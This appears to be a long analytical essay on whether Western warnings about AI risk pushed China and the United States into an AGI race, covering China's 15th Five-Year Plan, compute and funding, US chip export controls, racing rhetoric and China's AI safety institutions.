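The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national priorities for 2026 to 2030, is better evidence that the state is pursuing AGI. It encourages several kinds of AI, including agents, robots and swarms of cooperating systems, and includes the phrase 探索通用人工智能发展路径 ("explore development paths for general AI"). According to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), no major national policy document had used the term "general AI" since the Politburo's 2023 statement, and the word "explore" suggests neither a near date nor confidence in any one method.

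Euclera's English translation, which describes China as "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", is stronger than the original. The Chinese sentence, reproduced in the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, has no word for "actively".

Specialists again disagreed about the phrase. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan, the writer Johanna Costigan took it to mean "general-purpose" AI, a description of what the tool is for. Qian thinks the drafters meant AGI, because the next sentence uses a separate phrase, 通用大模型, for general-purpose large models. This is a good argument, since drafters who only wanted versatile chatbots would have had no reason to list the same goal twice. It also weakens Chan's claim, made a month before the plan came out, that official texts seem to use the term for something more modest than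 AGI.

The wording probably came from inside China. A May 2023 document from the city of Beijing used almost the same phrase, 探索通用人工智能新路径 ("exploring new paths toward AGI"). Qian also traces much of the surrounding passage to Chinese scientists. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University spoke about swarms of agents in a 2025 speech on AGI, and Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argued in 2024 that fusing general and specialist models was the way to reach AGI. By the standard of Sheehan's cases, the sentence echoes a municipal document and Chinese researchers, with no comparable echo of a Western warning.

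AGI still has a small place in the plan. Martin Chorzempa, an economist who contributed to the DigiChina collection, counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan, while AI Safety in China counted 30 in the new plan. On either count, AI had become far more important to planners, but general AI got only half a sentence in about 140 pages. The premier's work report for 2026, which covers a single year, omitted AGI, and Costigan inferred that officials see it as a longer-term goal. The plan sets a target of 500,000 base stations for an upgraded form of 5G, but no date or quantity for general AI.

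Another line in the plan is worded more ambitiously than the "explore" sentence, which Costigan thought was as close as the plan came to AGI. In a box of frontier research topics, the entry on brain science ends with the aim to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". However, this aim comes after research on brain diseases and continues the interest in brain-inspired computing that officials had shown in 2017. The entry on AI in the same box covers chips, software, model design, interpretability and data security.

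Official statements since March have kept to the same priorities. In his July keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi presented AI as a public good and praised open-source models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). In November, NDRC officials said they would extend AI Plus to more industries to find new sources of growth, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026). They have since prioritized using AI in mining, work at heights and disaster response.

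The MIIT official quoted in December went a little further, promising early planning for brain-inspired AI and "world models", which predict how an environment will respond to an action. Qian reports that one state-affiliated laboratory expects world models to become the main path to AGI. A ministry can therefore fund research that scientists see as a step towards AGI while treating it as ordinary industrial technology.

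### Computing power

According to ChinaTalk, China may have added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough in theory for several clusters of 100,000, but they were spread across many small data centres and a good number were underused. The believer in the debate blamed American export controls, and the sceptic blamed a lack of conviction about AGI. Kendra Schaefer, a technology analyst who wrote for the DigiChina collection, instead blamed local officials who had built data centres to meet targets, often without checking whether there was enough electricity or demand.

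The Five-Year Plan was meant to fix this by giving the central government control over where new capacity goes and creating a national network to send work to data centres with room to spare. Schaefer thinks the export controls pushed the planners towards getting more out of the hardware China already has.

This pooling is different from the concentration of computing power that a race would need. *织就算力一张网* (2026) ("Weaving a single computing network"), a newspaper feature from July, described a hub in Zhengzhou with tens of thousands of Chinese-made AI chips. Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen send it data and get the results back. An executive at the hub's operator said that better scheduling had raised use of the network from under 50 per cent to full capacity. Gao Wen said that computing should become as convenient as electricity.

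A laboratory racing to train the strongest possible model would instead want tens of thousands of chips to itself for months. According to the same feature, China's AI systems were processing 140 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day in March 2026, more than a thousand times as many as two years earlier. The need to serve those users is a sufficient reason to build the network.

The drafters did ask for feasibility studies on "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters". Officials also know how large the competition has become. In January, *人工智能产业发展研究报告* (2026), by MIIT's think tank CAICT, described a new stage of "gigawatt-level" competition. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. If Beijing builds such a cluster and gives it to one laboratory, the sceptics will have to reconsider, but so far it has only asked for studies.

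### Money

In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China pledged 1 trillion yuan over five years to support the AI industry. The bank's chairman called large models "a strategic pillar for ensuring national security", and officials from the main economic ministries attended the launch. A month later Alibaba pledged 380 billion yuan over three years for cloud computing and AI hardware. ChinaTalk's sceptic compared both pledges with American spending.

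| Investor | Purpose | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bank of China | The whole AI industry, 2025 onwards | $28 billion |
| Alibaba | Cloud and AI hardware, 2025 onwards | $17.5 billion |
| Stargate, the data centre project for OpenAI | Computing power, as planned | $100 billion |
| Amazon | Actual spending, 2024 | $77.8 billion |
| Microsoft | Actual spending, 2024 | $75.6 billion |
| Google | Actual spending, 2024 | $52.6 billion |

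The comparison overstates the bank's support for AI, because its trillion yuan must also cover robotics, new materials, biomanufacturing and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and similar aircraft. State bankers also prefer mature technologies to speculative research. But the chairman named computing centres as a priority, so some of the money may well go to large clusters.

Chinese spending on chips is larger but harder to interpret. The third round of the national chip fund was worth $47 billion, and Arcesati cites a Bloomberg report that Beijing was planning up to 500 billion yuan more in subsidies. China would need those chips to build AGI, but it would also want them for phones, cars and weapons even if AGI were impossible.

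American companies have continued to spend more. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says they are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres in the hope of reaching AGI. No Chinese programme on that scale, public or private, has come to light. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded in The Wire China in 2025 that there was no sign of major investment in a Manhattan-type project for AGI.

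### Local governments

The strongest case of official support for AGI is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which the Beijing municipal government and the Ministry of Science and Technology backed as a new institute in 2020. Its leader, Song-Chun Zhu, had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. Zhu wants a machine that sets its own tasks and acts on values, which is how he defines 通用人工智能 (AGI).

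BIGAI's brochure *迈向通用人工智能* ("Towards general AI", 2026) lists the support that followed. Zhu started special undergraduate classes in general AI at Peking and Tsinghua universities in 2021. In 2023 the institute and Peking University founded a national key laboratory. In 2024 his team presented a virtual little girl called Tong Tong as the world's first "general intelligent agent", and the city mentioned her in its annual work report. The state has therefore been paying for research on AGI in the full sense of the term since before ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023. But BIGAI is a research institute with an unusual approach, and nobody has given it the kind of chip supply that a leading American laboratory has.

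Other local governments took up the term "general AI" from 2023. Anhui province wrote a three-year plan for general AI and helped run a competition that drew more than 300 teams and offered subsidies to winners who set up businesses there. A similar contest in Inner Mongolia drew over 120 companies. In April 2025 Shanghai divided general AI into five fields, including robots, science and brain-inspired systems. Most of these governments wanted investment, and ChinaTalk's sceptic found that the detailed local plans were about health care, government services, traffic and driverless cars.

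Pursuing AGI and putting AI to everyday use may overlap. According to a CSET study of Wuhan, the city helps China progress towards general AI by exposing AI systems to real-world problems. Many Chinese scientists believe a machine must act in the physical world to become generally intelligent, so a city that fills its factories with AI may help them build AGI even if its officials only want higher output.

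The critics' argument is about officials who learned that AGI would bring power, so the aims of local officials matter too. In July 2026 the Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) set a goal of over 250 billion yuan for the city's core AI industry by 2030 and repeated the State Council's target of 90 per cent use. Chongqing also has an institute for general AI, but the goals are those of a city that wants jobs, tax revenue and Beijing's approval.

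### Companies and their investors

Many Chinese executives talk about AGI as freely as their American rivals do. Besides Liang, the founders of Moonshot and MiniMax and the chief executive of Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) have all said it is their goal. Robin Li, the Baidu chief who heard Musk's warning at Boao in 2015, is more doubtful, and has said that "today's most powerful AI is far from AGI".

Alibaba has gone furthest. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was now certain and that AI would go on to become a superintelligence able to improve itself. According to Qian, Wu thinks models can learn only so much from what people have written, so they must work in the physical world and learn from the results. He expects them eventually to build their own training systems and redesign themselves. Bostrom's and Shanahan's books both discussed self-improving machines, and they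 may have influenced Wu, directly or indirectly. But when he explained why AGI was worth having, he said that wages make up about half of the world's output, so a machine that did most human work would create the largest industry on earth.

Investors were slower to back Chinese AI start-ups. In April 2025, none of the main ones was worth more than $3.3 billion, leaving aside DeepSeek, which had no outside shareholders. Fifteen months later, Fortune (2026) reported that Z.ai's value on the Hong Kong stock market had at times passed HK$1 trillion ($127.6 billion), though its revenue the year before was only $106 million. Investors had been impressed by its GLM-5.2 model, which was particularly good at coding. The shares then lost 40 per cent in two days when Moonshot released Kimi K3. ChinaTalk said in 2025 that it would watch for a radical concentration of resources by the government or major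 investors, and for a change of tone in public statements, as signs of a change of course. Investors have since put a great deal of money behind a few companies, which is at least part of the first sign.

Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 refute anyone who said that Chinese companies had given up on the frontier or fallen hopelessly behind, but strong models from private companies cannot show that the government is pursuing AGI. By September 2026, an article in The Wire China had argued that the two models refuted the people who thought Chinese laboratories weren't focused on the frontier. It blamed their mistake on analysts who took Beijing's interest in deployment as proof that China was "not AGI-pilled", slang for not being convinced that AGI is near and will change everything. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* made a similar point about American complacency. But Chan had already distinguished the companies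 from the government, writing that the companies wanted AGI and the government seemed not to be focused on it.

Beijing can help the companies without sharing their beliefs. Charles Sun, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, wrote that public buyers favour domestic products and that subsidies have reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese chips. He saw no sign of the state telling companies which models to build. The state still benefits from the companies' work. Kimi K3 came out on the day that Xi opened the Shanghai conference, and DigiChina's *Forum* on the event called the release "seemingly coordinated". *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, claimed the model for the "China team".

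Beijing still lets companies publish models like this one. Laboratory heads at the conference told Asia Society's delegates that nobody was pressing them to stop, although press reports said the government was considering limits on the export of advanced models. Such limits would count as a sign of racing under Chan's test, but Beijing might also want them for commercial reasons or to stop foreigners from misusing the models.

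### Does Beijing believe in AGI?

Loke and Ó hÉigeartaigh reported that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon and saw current methods as promising but probably insufficient. Chan adds that Chinese policymakers seem to treat AI like electricity or the internet, a technology that nobody "wins". The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push*, a reading of the Five-Year Plan, likewise found that planners treat AI as a general-purpose technology.

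Chan's other explanation is that people in China do not usually assume that the first country to reach AGI will keep its lead for ever. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist, told a conference in Beijing that Chinese teams can rapidly copy a technical path once someone has proved that it works. A government that thought this way would have little reason to race to build AGI, even if it believed everything Hinton had said about its power. But Chan's examples are scientists and executives. Officials may think differently, as the two professors who warned of an "AGI surprise strike" in *PLA Daily* did.

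The best evidence that Western warnings alerted China to the strategic value of AGI comes from Gao Wen. In February 2025 he wrote in *People's Daily* that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI, and called AI the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". His research team had cited Bostrom four years earlier and used "strong AI" to mean AGI. If any adviser passed on the idea that AGI was a strategic prize, Gao is a likely candidate. But Xi had already described AI in 2018 as "a key strategic lever" in global technological competition. Gao also wrote his article just after DeepSeek had given Chinese scientists reason for optimism, so it can be explained without a Western warning.

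Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", which fits the record of 2026 better than either the Jamestown Foundation's view or the idea that Chinese officials ignore AGI altogether. A secret programme is still possible. Chan doubts there is one because officials use the term openly and let companies do the same, but a government could allow that and still hide a military project. The shortage of advanced chips is a better reason for doubt, since a secret attempt on the American scale would take many chips away from companies that already complain of having too few.

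The words officials use are also an unreliable guide to what laboratories do. Qian cites the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute, which reported in 2025 that its system had found over 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax claimed that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. American companies would call this a step towards self-improving AI, which many of them expect to lead to AGI, but the Shanghai researchers presented their work as a contribution to AI Plus.

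The best-known recent Western scenarios, such as *AI 2027*, describe software that automates AI research and quickly becomes more capable than the people who built it. Many of the Chinese scientists whose ideas reached the Five-Year Plan expect a slower route to AGI through robots and physical experience, partly because China has many factories but few advanced chips. If the Chinese government had learned about AGI from the warnings and feared coming second, it would probably have paid more attention to the route they describe, although officials could have taken the goal from foreigners and the route from their own scientists.

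## Did risk warnings feed the race through American policy?

The Chinese state has worked harder at making its own chips than at building AGI, and American export controls are an obvious reason. Critics who favour the indirect version of the argument trace those controls to the people who warned about AI. Researchers who feared an AI catastrophe did help develop the idea behind the controls, and at least one went on to work for the government that introduced them. Their effect on American policy is less clear, because officials had other reasons to restrict chips and many of the loudest advocates of racing rejected the warnings.

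### The idea behind the controls

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration stopped American companies such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China, and restricted sales of the tools for making them. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* called the policy "a genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations". Later rules changed the performance thresholds for restricted chips, blacklisted companies across China's chip industry, and tried to control where in the world anyone could install large numbers of advanced chips.

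The Trump administration has gone back and forth on chip exports. In April 2025 it banned sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, and in May it withdrew Biden's worldwide scheme. By autumn it had let some sales to China resume, and in December Trump announced that he would license sales of the more powerful H200.

In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo, a critic of the controls, traces them to two ideas. One is "compute governance", the proposal to control AI by controlling the hardware it needs. Triolo says it first became popular among AI alignment researchers. Bostrom contributed indirectly, through early papers on the strategic implications of openness in AI, and a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin, Jack Clark and others treated computing power as a key factor. These researchers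 were concerned about misuse by anyone. By Triolo's account, the concern narrowed in 2021 and 2022 to China, as an authoritarian state that might misuse AI and as a rival that might reach AGI first.

The other idea is the "choke point", a technology that a rival needs and cannot easily make for itself. Its most powerful advocate was Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. In a speech in the autumn of 2022, he listed microelectronics, quantum information systems and AI among the technologies that mattered for national security. A policymaker can want a choke point without believing in AGI, and Sullivan's inclusion of quantum computing suggests that he was thinking about technological leadership in general.

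### The people who moved into government

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation by Transformer, a publication that covers AI and politics, names several people who connect the debate on AI risk to the controls.

| Person | Connection to the debate on AI risk | Part in American policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jason Matheny | Studied existential risk at Bostrom's institute in Oxford | Worked at the National Security Commission on AI, and among the officials behind the controls |
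| Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan | Came from CSET, which receives money from a funder of AI safety work | White House advisers on technology |
| Eric Schmidt | Later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* | Chaired the commission, whose 2021 report asked for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment |
| Dario Amodei | Co-wrote an early paper on AI safety; signed the extinction statement | Has campaigned for tighter controls as head of Anthropic |

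Open Philanthropy, a foundation that focuses on global catastrophic risks, has funded CSET, RAND, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Triolo says that former CSET officials in the White House and the Commerce Department drove the controls and strongly influenced Sullivan, though he does not name the officials.

The evidence comes from fewer sources than it seems to. Transformer's article draws on *When the Chips Are Down*, an unpublished paper of April 2026 by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. The article's writer is one of the four, and Hashim edits Transformer, so the article and the paper count as one investigation. That investigation mainly concerns how technology companies and investors used the idea of a race with China to argue for export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. For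 the claim about Matheny, Chhabra and Buchanan, Transformer relies on WIRED's reporting.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. That probably makes the article more credible on this point, since a publication has little reason to exaggerate its funder's part in a policy it criticises.

This evidence shows where people worked and who funded their employers, but not why they wanted the controls. People can work at a think tank without sharing its funder's fears, and CSET employed specialists in China, semiconductors and military technology who had other, ordinary reasons for wanting to limit Chinese access to chips.

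### What officials wanted in 2022

The first controls came nearly eight weeks before ChatGPT. Transformer says that the ideas of imminent AGI, a sudden takeoff and a decisive strategic advantage became popular in American policy circles after ChatGPT, but also that fear of a rival reaching AGI first partly motivated Biden's whole containment strategy. Both statements can be true if a few officials held these beliefs in 2022 and many more adopted them later.

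The administration publicly justified the controls on military grounds. Triolo, who considers those grounds mistaken, says it cited China's policy of fusing civilian and military research and the possibility that chips would go into supercomputers that model weapons. According to TIME, the United States began using export controls to hold back Chinese AI in Trump's first term. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how the government first restricted particular Chinese firms and then widened the restrictions. Both parties in Congress welcomed the 2022 rules, and Republicans asked for more, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025).

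Washington would therefore very probably have restricted chip sales to China even without Bostrom's warnings. The warnings are more likely to have affected how far the restrictions went. Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, recalled in WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* that the White House pushed to restrict more items while his department wanted a more tailored approach. Chhabra and Buchanan sided with the White House. If belief in AGI made them want a longer list, the warnings had an effect, but an official who worried only about missiles might have wanted the same list.

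There is better evidence that belief in AGI motivated later policy. In January 2025, Axios reported that Biden's senior officials had calculated every move to keep China from beating America to powerful AI. At about the same time, TIME reported that some officials thought the first superpower to reach AGI would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, with new weapons and an economy that left its competitor behind. TIME added that this only underlined what they had been arguing for years. So even then, AGI seems to have strengthened a case for controls that these officials already accepted.

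The case for keeping strict controls has since come to rely more on AGI. When Trump agreed to license the H200, Sullivan called the decision "nuts". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* replied that the critics' concerns depended on superintelligence being near. The models of 2026 have contradicted its view that progress had reached a plateau, but the link it identified is real, because a rival's access to chips matters more if whoever is ahead in two or three years will stay ahead for good.

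### From a warning to a case for racing

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* contains both the warning and the case for racing, so it shows what someone has to add to the warning to argue for a race. *Panda vs. Eagle* (Brakel, 2024), the Future of Life Institute's reply, quotes him as saying that controlling systems much smarter than people is an unsolved problem and that failure could easily be catastrophic. The signatories of the pause letter would have agreed. But Aschenbrenner added the claim that "the torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first".

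He connected the two claims by arguing that a lead is useful for safety. A country that is well ahead can slow down at the critical moment and use the time to make its systems controllable. It can also negotiate from strength and bring others into an international safety regime. If he is right, a person who fears an AI catastrophe should want America to race.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, attack Aschenbrenner's assumptions. He assumed that China would let America reach superintelligence without starting a preventive war, and that Washington could then intimidate Beijing or disarm it without unacceptable harm. He also assumed that an American government with a lead would use it to work on safety. The Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI, and Rendall and colleagues think it has shown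 little concern for whether a superintelligence would be under control. They add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home.

Brakel starts from Aschenbrenner's premises and concludes that America should cooperate, because the prospect of permanent American dominance would tempt rivals to strike first. Both think AGI would be powerful and dangerous, but they disagree about what China would do and whether a lead can be used to improve safety. The warnings alone do not settle either question.

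*Superintelligence Strategy* combines warnings about AI risk with advice on competition. Of its three authors, Hendrycks heads the centre that published the extinction statement, and Schmidt chaired the commission that asked for tighter controls. The third, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, had marked Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier with a full-page newspaper advertisement headed "America Must Win the AI War". The paper warns that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind, and compares this to global Russian roulette. It also argues that America should stay competitive and expects states to threaten one another's AI projects. A Chinese strategist could conclude from it that leading Americans fear a race and are preparing for one.

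According to Triolo, Amodei warned in 2017 that an AI race between America and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". By 2024 he was proposing an "entente", an idea he credited to a draft from RAND. Under it, a group of democracies would develop AI quickly, deny their rivals key chips, and offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits if they changed their political systems. He still warned of catastrophe, and in September 2026 he called for slower development. In his case, fear of AGI clearly contributed to a policy of containing China.

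### Racing talk from people who rejected the warnings

Much of the American talk of an AI race with China had little to do with risk researchers. It began in earnest in 2017, when China's State Council published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate, without appealing to superintelligence, that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

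Some of the most committed supporters of the race have cited competition with China to argue against the warnings. The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay opposing AI safety regulation, called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. In 2024 his firm paid for a website to tell Californians that a bill requiring safety tests on powerful models would let China take the lead. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes the race as a critical asset for American AI companies because it wins them government patronage. Without the warnings there would have been no safety bill to oppose, but companies would still have wanted contracts and subsidies.

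Politicians of both parties now talk about beating China in AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, saying at a hearing in May 2025 that "America has to beat China in the AI race", and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, saying that "we want to win against China". Both senators used language that could describe any contest between two large economies.

### The commission and the Action Plan

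On 19 November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, the bipartisan body that advises Congress, published an annual report whose first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters, in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, that the commission stressed partnerships between government and industry but gave no specific investment strategy.

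The journalist Garrison Lovely examined the evidence for the proposal in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, had told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Lovely found only a handful of references to AGI in the 793-page report, all in passages recommending that America race to build it, and none supported Helberg's claim. The report also confused ChatGPT with the models behind it, and OpenAI with a model. Lovely did not rule out that China was racing, but he thought a commission with good evidence would have published it.

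The commission adopted the risk researchers' description of AGI as a machine that outperforms the best human minds, but not their main conclusion. In 2023 Hendrycks had compared AI to the atomic bomb to argue for caution, whereas the commission used a comparison with the bomb as a model for procurement. It is reasonable to suspect that warnings had made such a machine seem plausible to the commissioners. Aschenbrenner's essay had been out for five months and was popular in Washington, so it is more likely than the pause letter to have influenced them. There is no testimony from a commissioner either way.

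The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was about a different kind of race, one for market share. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes the tagline on its cover, "Winning the Race", and Transformer quotes the plan's opening description of the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The administration planned to remove regulations, speed up the building of data centres, and export American hardware and software as widely as possible. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, said winning meant a world running on American technology instead of China's. His colleague Sriram Krishnan explicitly rejected the belief that the critics say the warnings spread, dismissing talk of AGI arriving soon as a harmful distraction that events had more or less disproved.

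### How Beijing answered

The Chinese government has responded to the controls much more clearly than to American talk about AGI. In December 2022 it challenged them at the World Trade Organization. The Wire China describes a cycle of retaliation in which Beijing restricted American access to more and more critical minerals and rare earths, which manufacturers need for products from electric cars to weapons. Triolo writes that by May 2025 these measures included outright bans.

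Chinese official statements complain about obstruction and accusation. In April 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to American claims that Chinese companies were taking the intellectual property of AI laboratories. CGTN's *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026) reports that he called the claims "utterly groundless" and urged Washington to stop "technological coercion". In September, spokeswoman Mao Ning rejected an American intelligence advisory about distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* reports that she attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance. Neither was speaking about the chip controls or AGI, although Beijing usually cites self-reliance to justify its spending on chips too.

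Chinese officials are not known to have replied publicly to the commission's Manhattan Project proposal, perhaps because they thought a commission that cannot spend money did not deserve a reply. The Action Plan drew at least one private reaction. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Although this is only one remark at one meeting, it is the most direct evidence that American racing talk has influenced the Chinese debate on AI, and it suggests an effect on safety rules, not on the desire for AGI.

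*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* finds that the controls raised Chinese companies' costs and made planning harder, and that the companies adapted by turning to permitted chips, more efficient models and better software. Steve Hsu's impression of a "coalescence of effort" in Beijing fits this, as does the state's spending on chipmaking. The controls probably sped up China's drive for an independent chip industry. China would need one to compete for AGI without American suppliers, but it would want one anyway, because Washington has changed the rules so often.

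### Can racing talk create its own race?

Some researchers on AI risk worried about this before the controls existed. In *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that either a race or the narrative of one could encourage people to cut corners on safety or raise the risk of conflict. In a later chapter, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Rendall and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that the story of China racing America to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". According to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

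A false claim that China is racing to AGI could still become true. If Chinese leaders hear often enough that America intends to reach AGI first and use it against them, they may decide they have to compete. Rendall and colleagues say that China does not appear to be racing but "may feel compelled to do so if the AI race narrative takes hold". Triolo thinks this is already happening. Lovely compares the commission's claims to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead in missiles that turned out not to exist. Those warnings helped to justify a huge American build-up.

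In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern asks what America would do after winning, since the rivals it had spurred on might catch up within a year or two. He doubts that Americans would be willing to bomb or sabotage a Chinese programme to keep their lead. He notes that the leaders of the original Manhattan Project eventually learned they had no serious rival in Germany or Japan, and that the project's success made everyone else want the bomb.

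These arguments are less independent than the number of names suggests. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the 2018 paper, the chapter and *When the Chips Are Down*, and Rendall and colleagues cite all of this group's recent work, along with Triolo and Lovely. American politicians and executives have also talked about an AI race with China since 2017, yet the same writers say that in 2026 China is still not racing for AGI. By their own account, then, eight or nine years of such talk have not produced the race they fear. They can answer that talk about AGI in particular became loud only after ChatGPT, and that a response might take years or require a more credible threat. Their claim is therefore a plausible forecast, but Beijing's conduct so far does not confirm it.

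The evidence better supports a milder version of the claim, in which each government took the other's announcements as a reason for its own. China's State Council wrote in its 2017 AI plan that it had to act because other governments were publishing AI strategies. American officials and companies then used that plan as proof that the United States had to act. These announcements were about industry and security, so neither side needed warnings about extinction to keep responding to the other.

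### Would China compete anyway?

Supporters of the controls reply that China was always going to compete. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes that they usually say this instead of arguing that a race is worth provoking. They have good evidence of Chinese ambition. Xi told officials to "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies at a Politburo study session in October 2018, four years before the chip controls, as translated in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. China had also begun to finance its own chip industry before 2022.

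But this shows only that China wanted to lead in AI, while the case for racing depends on China wanting AGI in order to dominate others. Washington loses little by offering a deal on the most dangerous systems if Beijing mostly wants better factories, but Beijing might break the deal if it is set on supremacy.

The supporters also argue that controls slow China down enough to lengthen America's lead on balance, even if they provoke some extra effort. Jack Clark, by then at Anthropic, made this argument in May 2025, saying that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power. Many Chinese AI companies say that they have too few advanced chips, which supports his argument.

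Others doubt how much the controls slow China. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, called them "speed bumps" and said that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand". Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reported that smuggling was widespread, with Malaysia and Singapore allegedly serving as grey markets, and criticised both administrations for treating chips as a prize to withhold or trade. Triolo treats the policy as a failure.

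The controls can have both effects, since a shortage of chips limits what Chinese laboratories can train this year and gives the state a reason to fund chip factories that will be important in ten years. Whether this makes a race to AGI more or less dangerous depends largely on when AGI arrives. The delay will matter more if AGI comes within a few years, but if it takes decades, America will have used up its leverage and created a rival chip industry. People who expect AGI soon therefore have a stronger reason to support the controls, and the warnings could still be influencing policy in this way.

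### Dividing the blame

The critics' charge looks different for each group that gave warnings. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter came out five months after the first chip controls, so it cannot have caused them. The letter did not mention China, and its signatories have little responsibility for what others later did in the name of beating China.

The researchers who developed compute governance bear more responsibility. They offered governments a way to control AI, and some of their colleagues joined the administration that used it against China. They probably made the export controls somewhat broader, but the choke-point strategy, the military arguments and the support in Congress would most likely have produced controls without them.

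The people who turned fear of AGI into a case for racing deserve most of the blame for that case. Aschenbrenner added the claims about China and about how a lead could be used, and the commission left out the danger while keeping the claim that AGI was worth winning. Companies that wanted contracts or freedom from regulation repeated the conclusion, sometimes while mocking the fear. Beijing's documented complaints are about the chips and the accusations, not about anything Bostrom or Hinton wrote.

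This was foreseeable. Amodei had described the race in 2017, and Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh had described the risk of race rhetoric in 2018. Anyone who later told governments that AGI would confer a decisive advantage knew, or could easily have learned, that some of them would want to race for it.

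## Did the warnings make Beijing more cautious?

Western warnings helped a small group of Chinese scientists and policy advisers persuade their government to take catastrophic AI risk more seriously. This is the best-documented effect of the warnings on Chinese policy, and it is nearly the opposite of what the critics describe. The size of the effect is harder to judge, because officials have said a lot about the danger but given up very little to reduce it.

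### From a signature to an institute

In February 2025, alongside an international AI summit in Paris, Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) and presented it as China's version of the AI safety institutes that Britain and America had announced in 2023. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment, traces the association's origins using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language articles and Party documents.

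A few Chinese scientists were already worried about catastrophic risks in the late 2010s. In 2021, ethical norms from Xue Lan's committee made human control a policy issue, but regulators were still mainly concerned with politically sensitive content.

In 2023 these scientists gained foreign allies. Chinese academics and business leaders signed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement in May, and in October some of the country's best-known AI scientists joined Western colleagues in a letter from Oxford calling for coordinated global action. The next month Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park on the most advanced AI and, controversially, invited China. The Chinese government signed the summit's declaration, which acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

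Singer and colleagues conclude that Chinese participation in the statement and the summit "legitimized AI safety as a potential policy priority", though one that ranked below economic growth. An adviser whose concerns might have sounded like science fiction before Bletchley could now cite a declaration that the Chinese government had signed.

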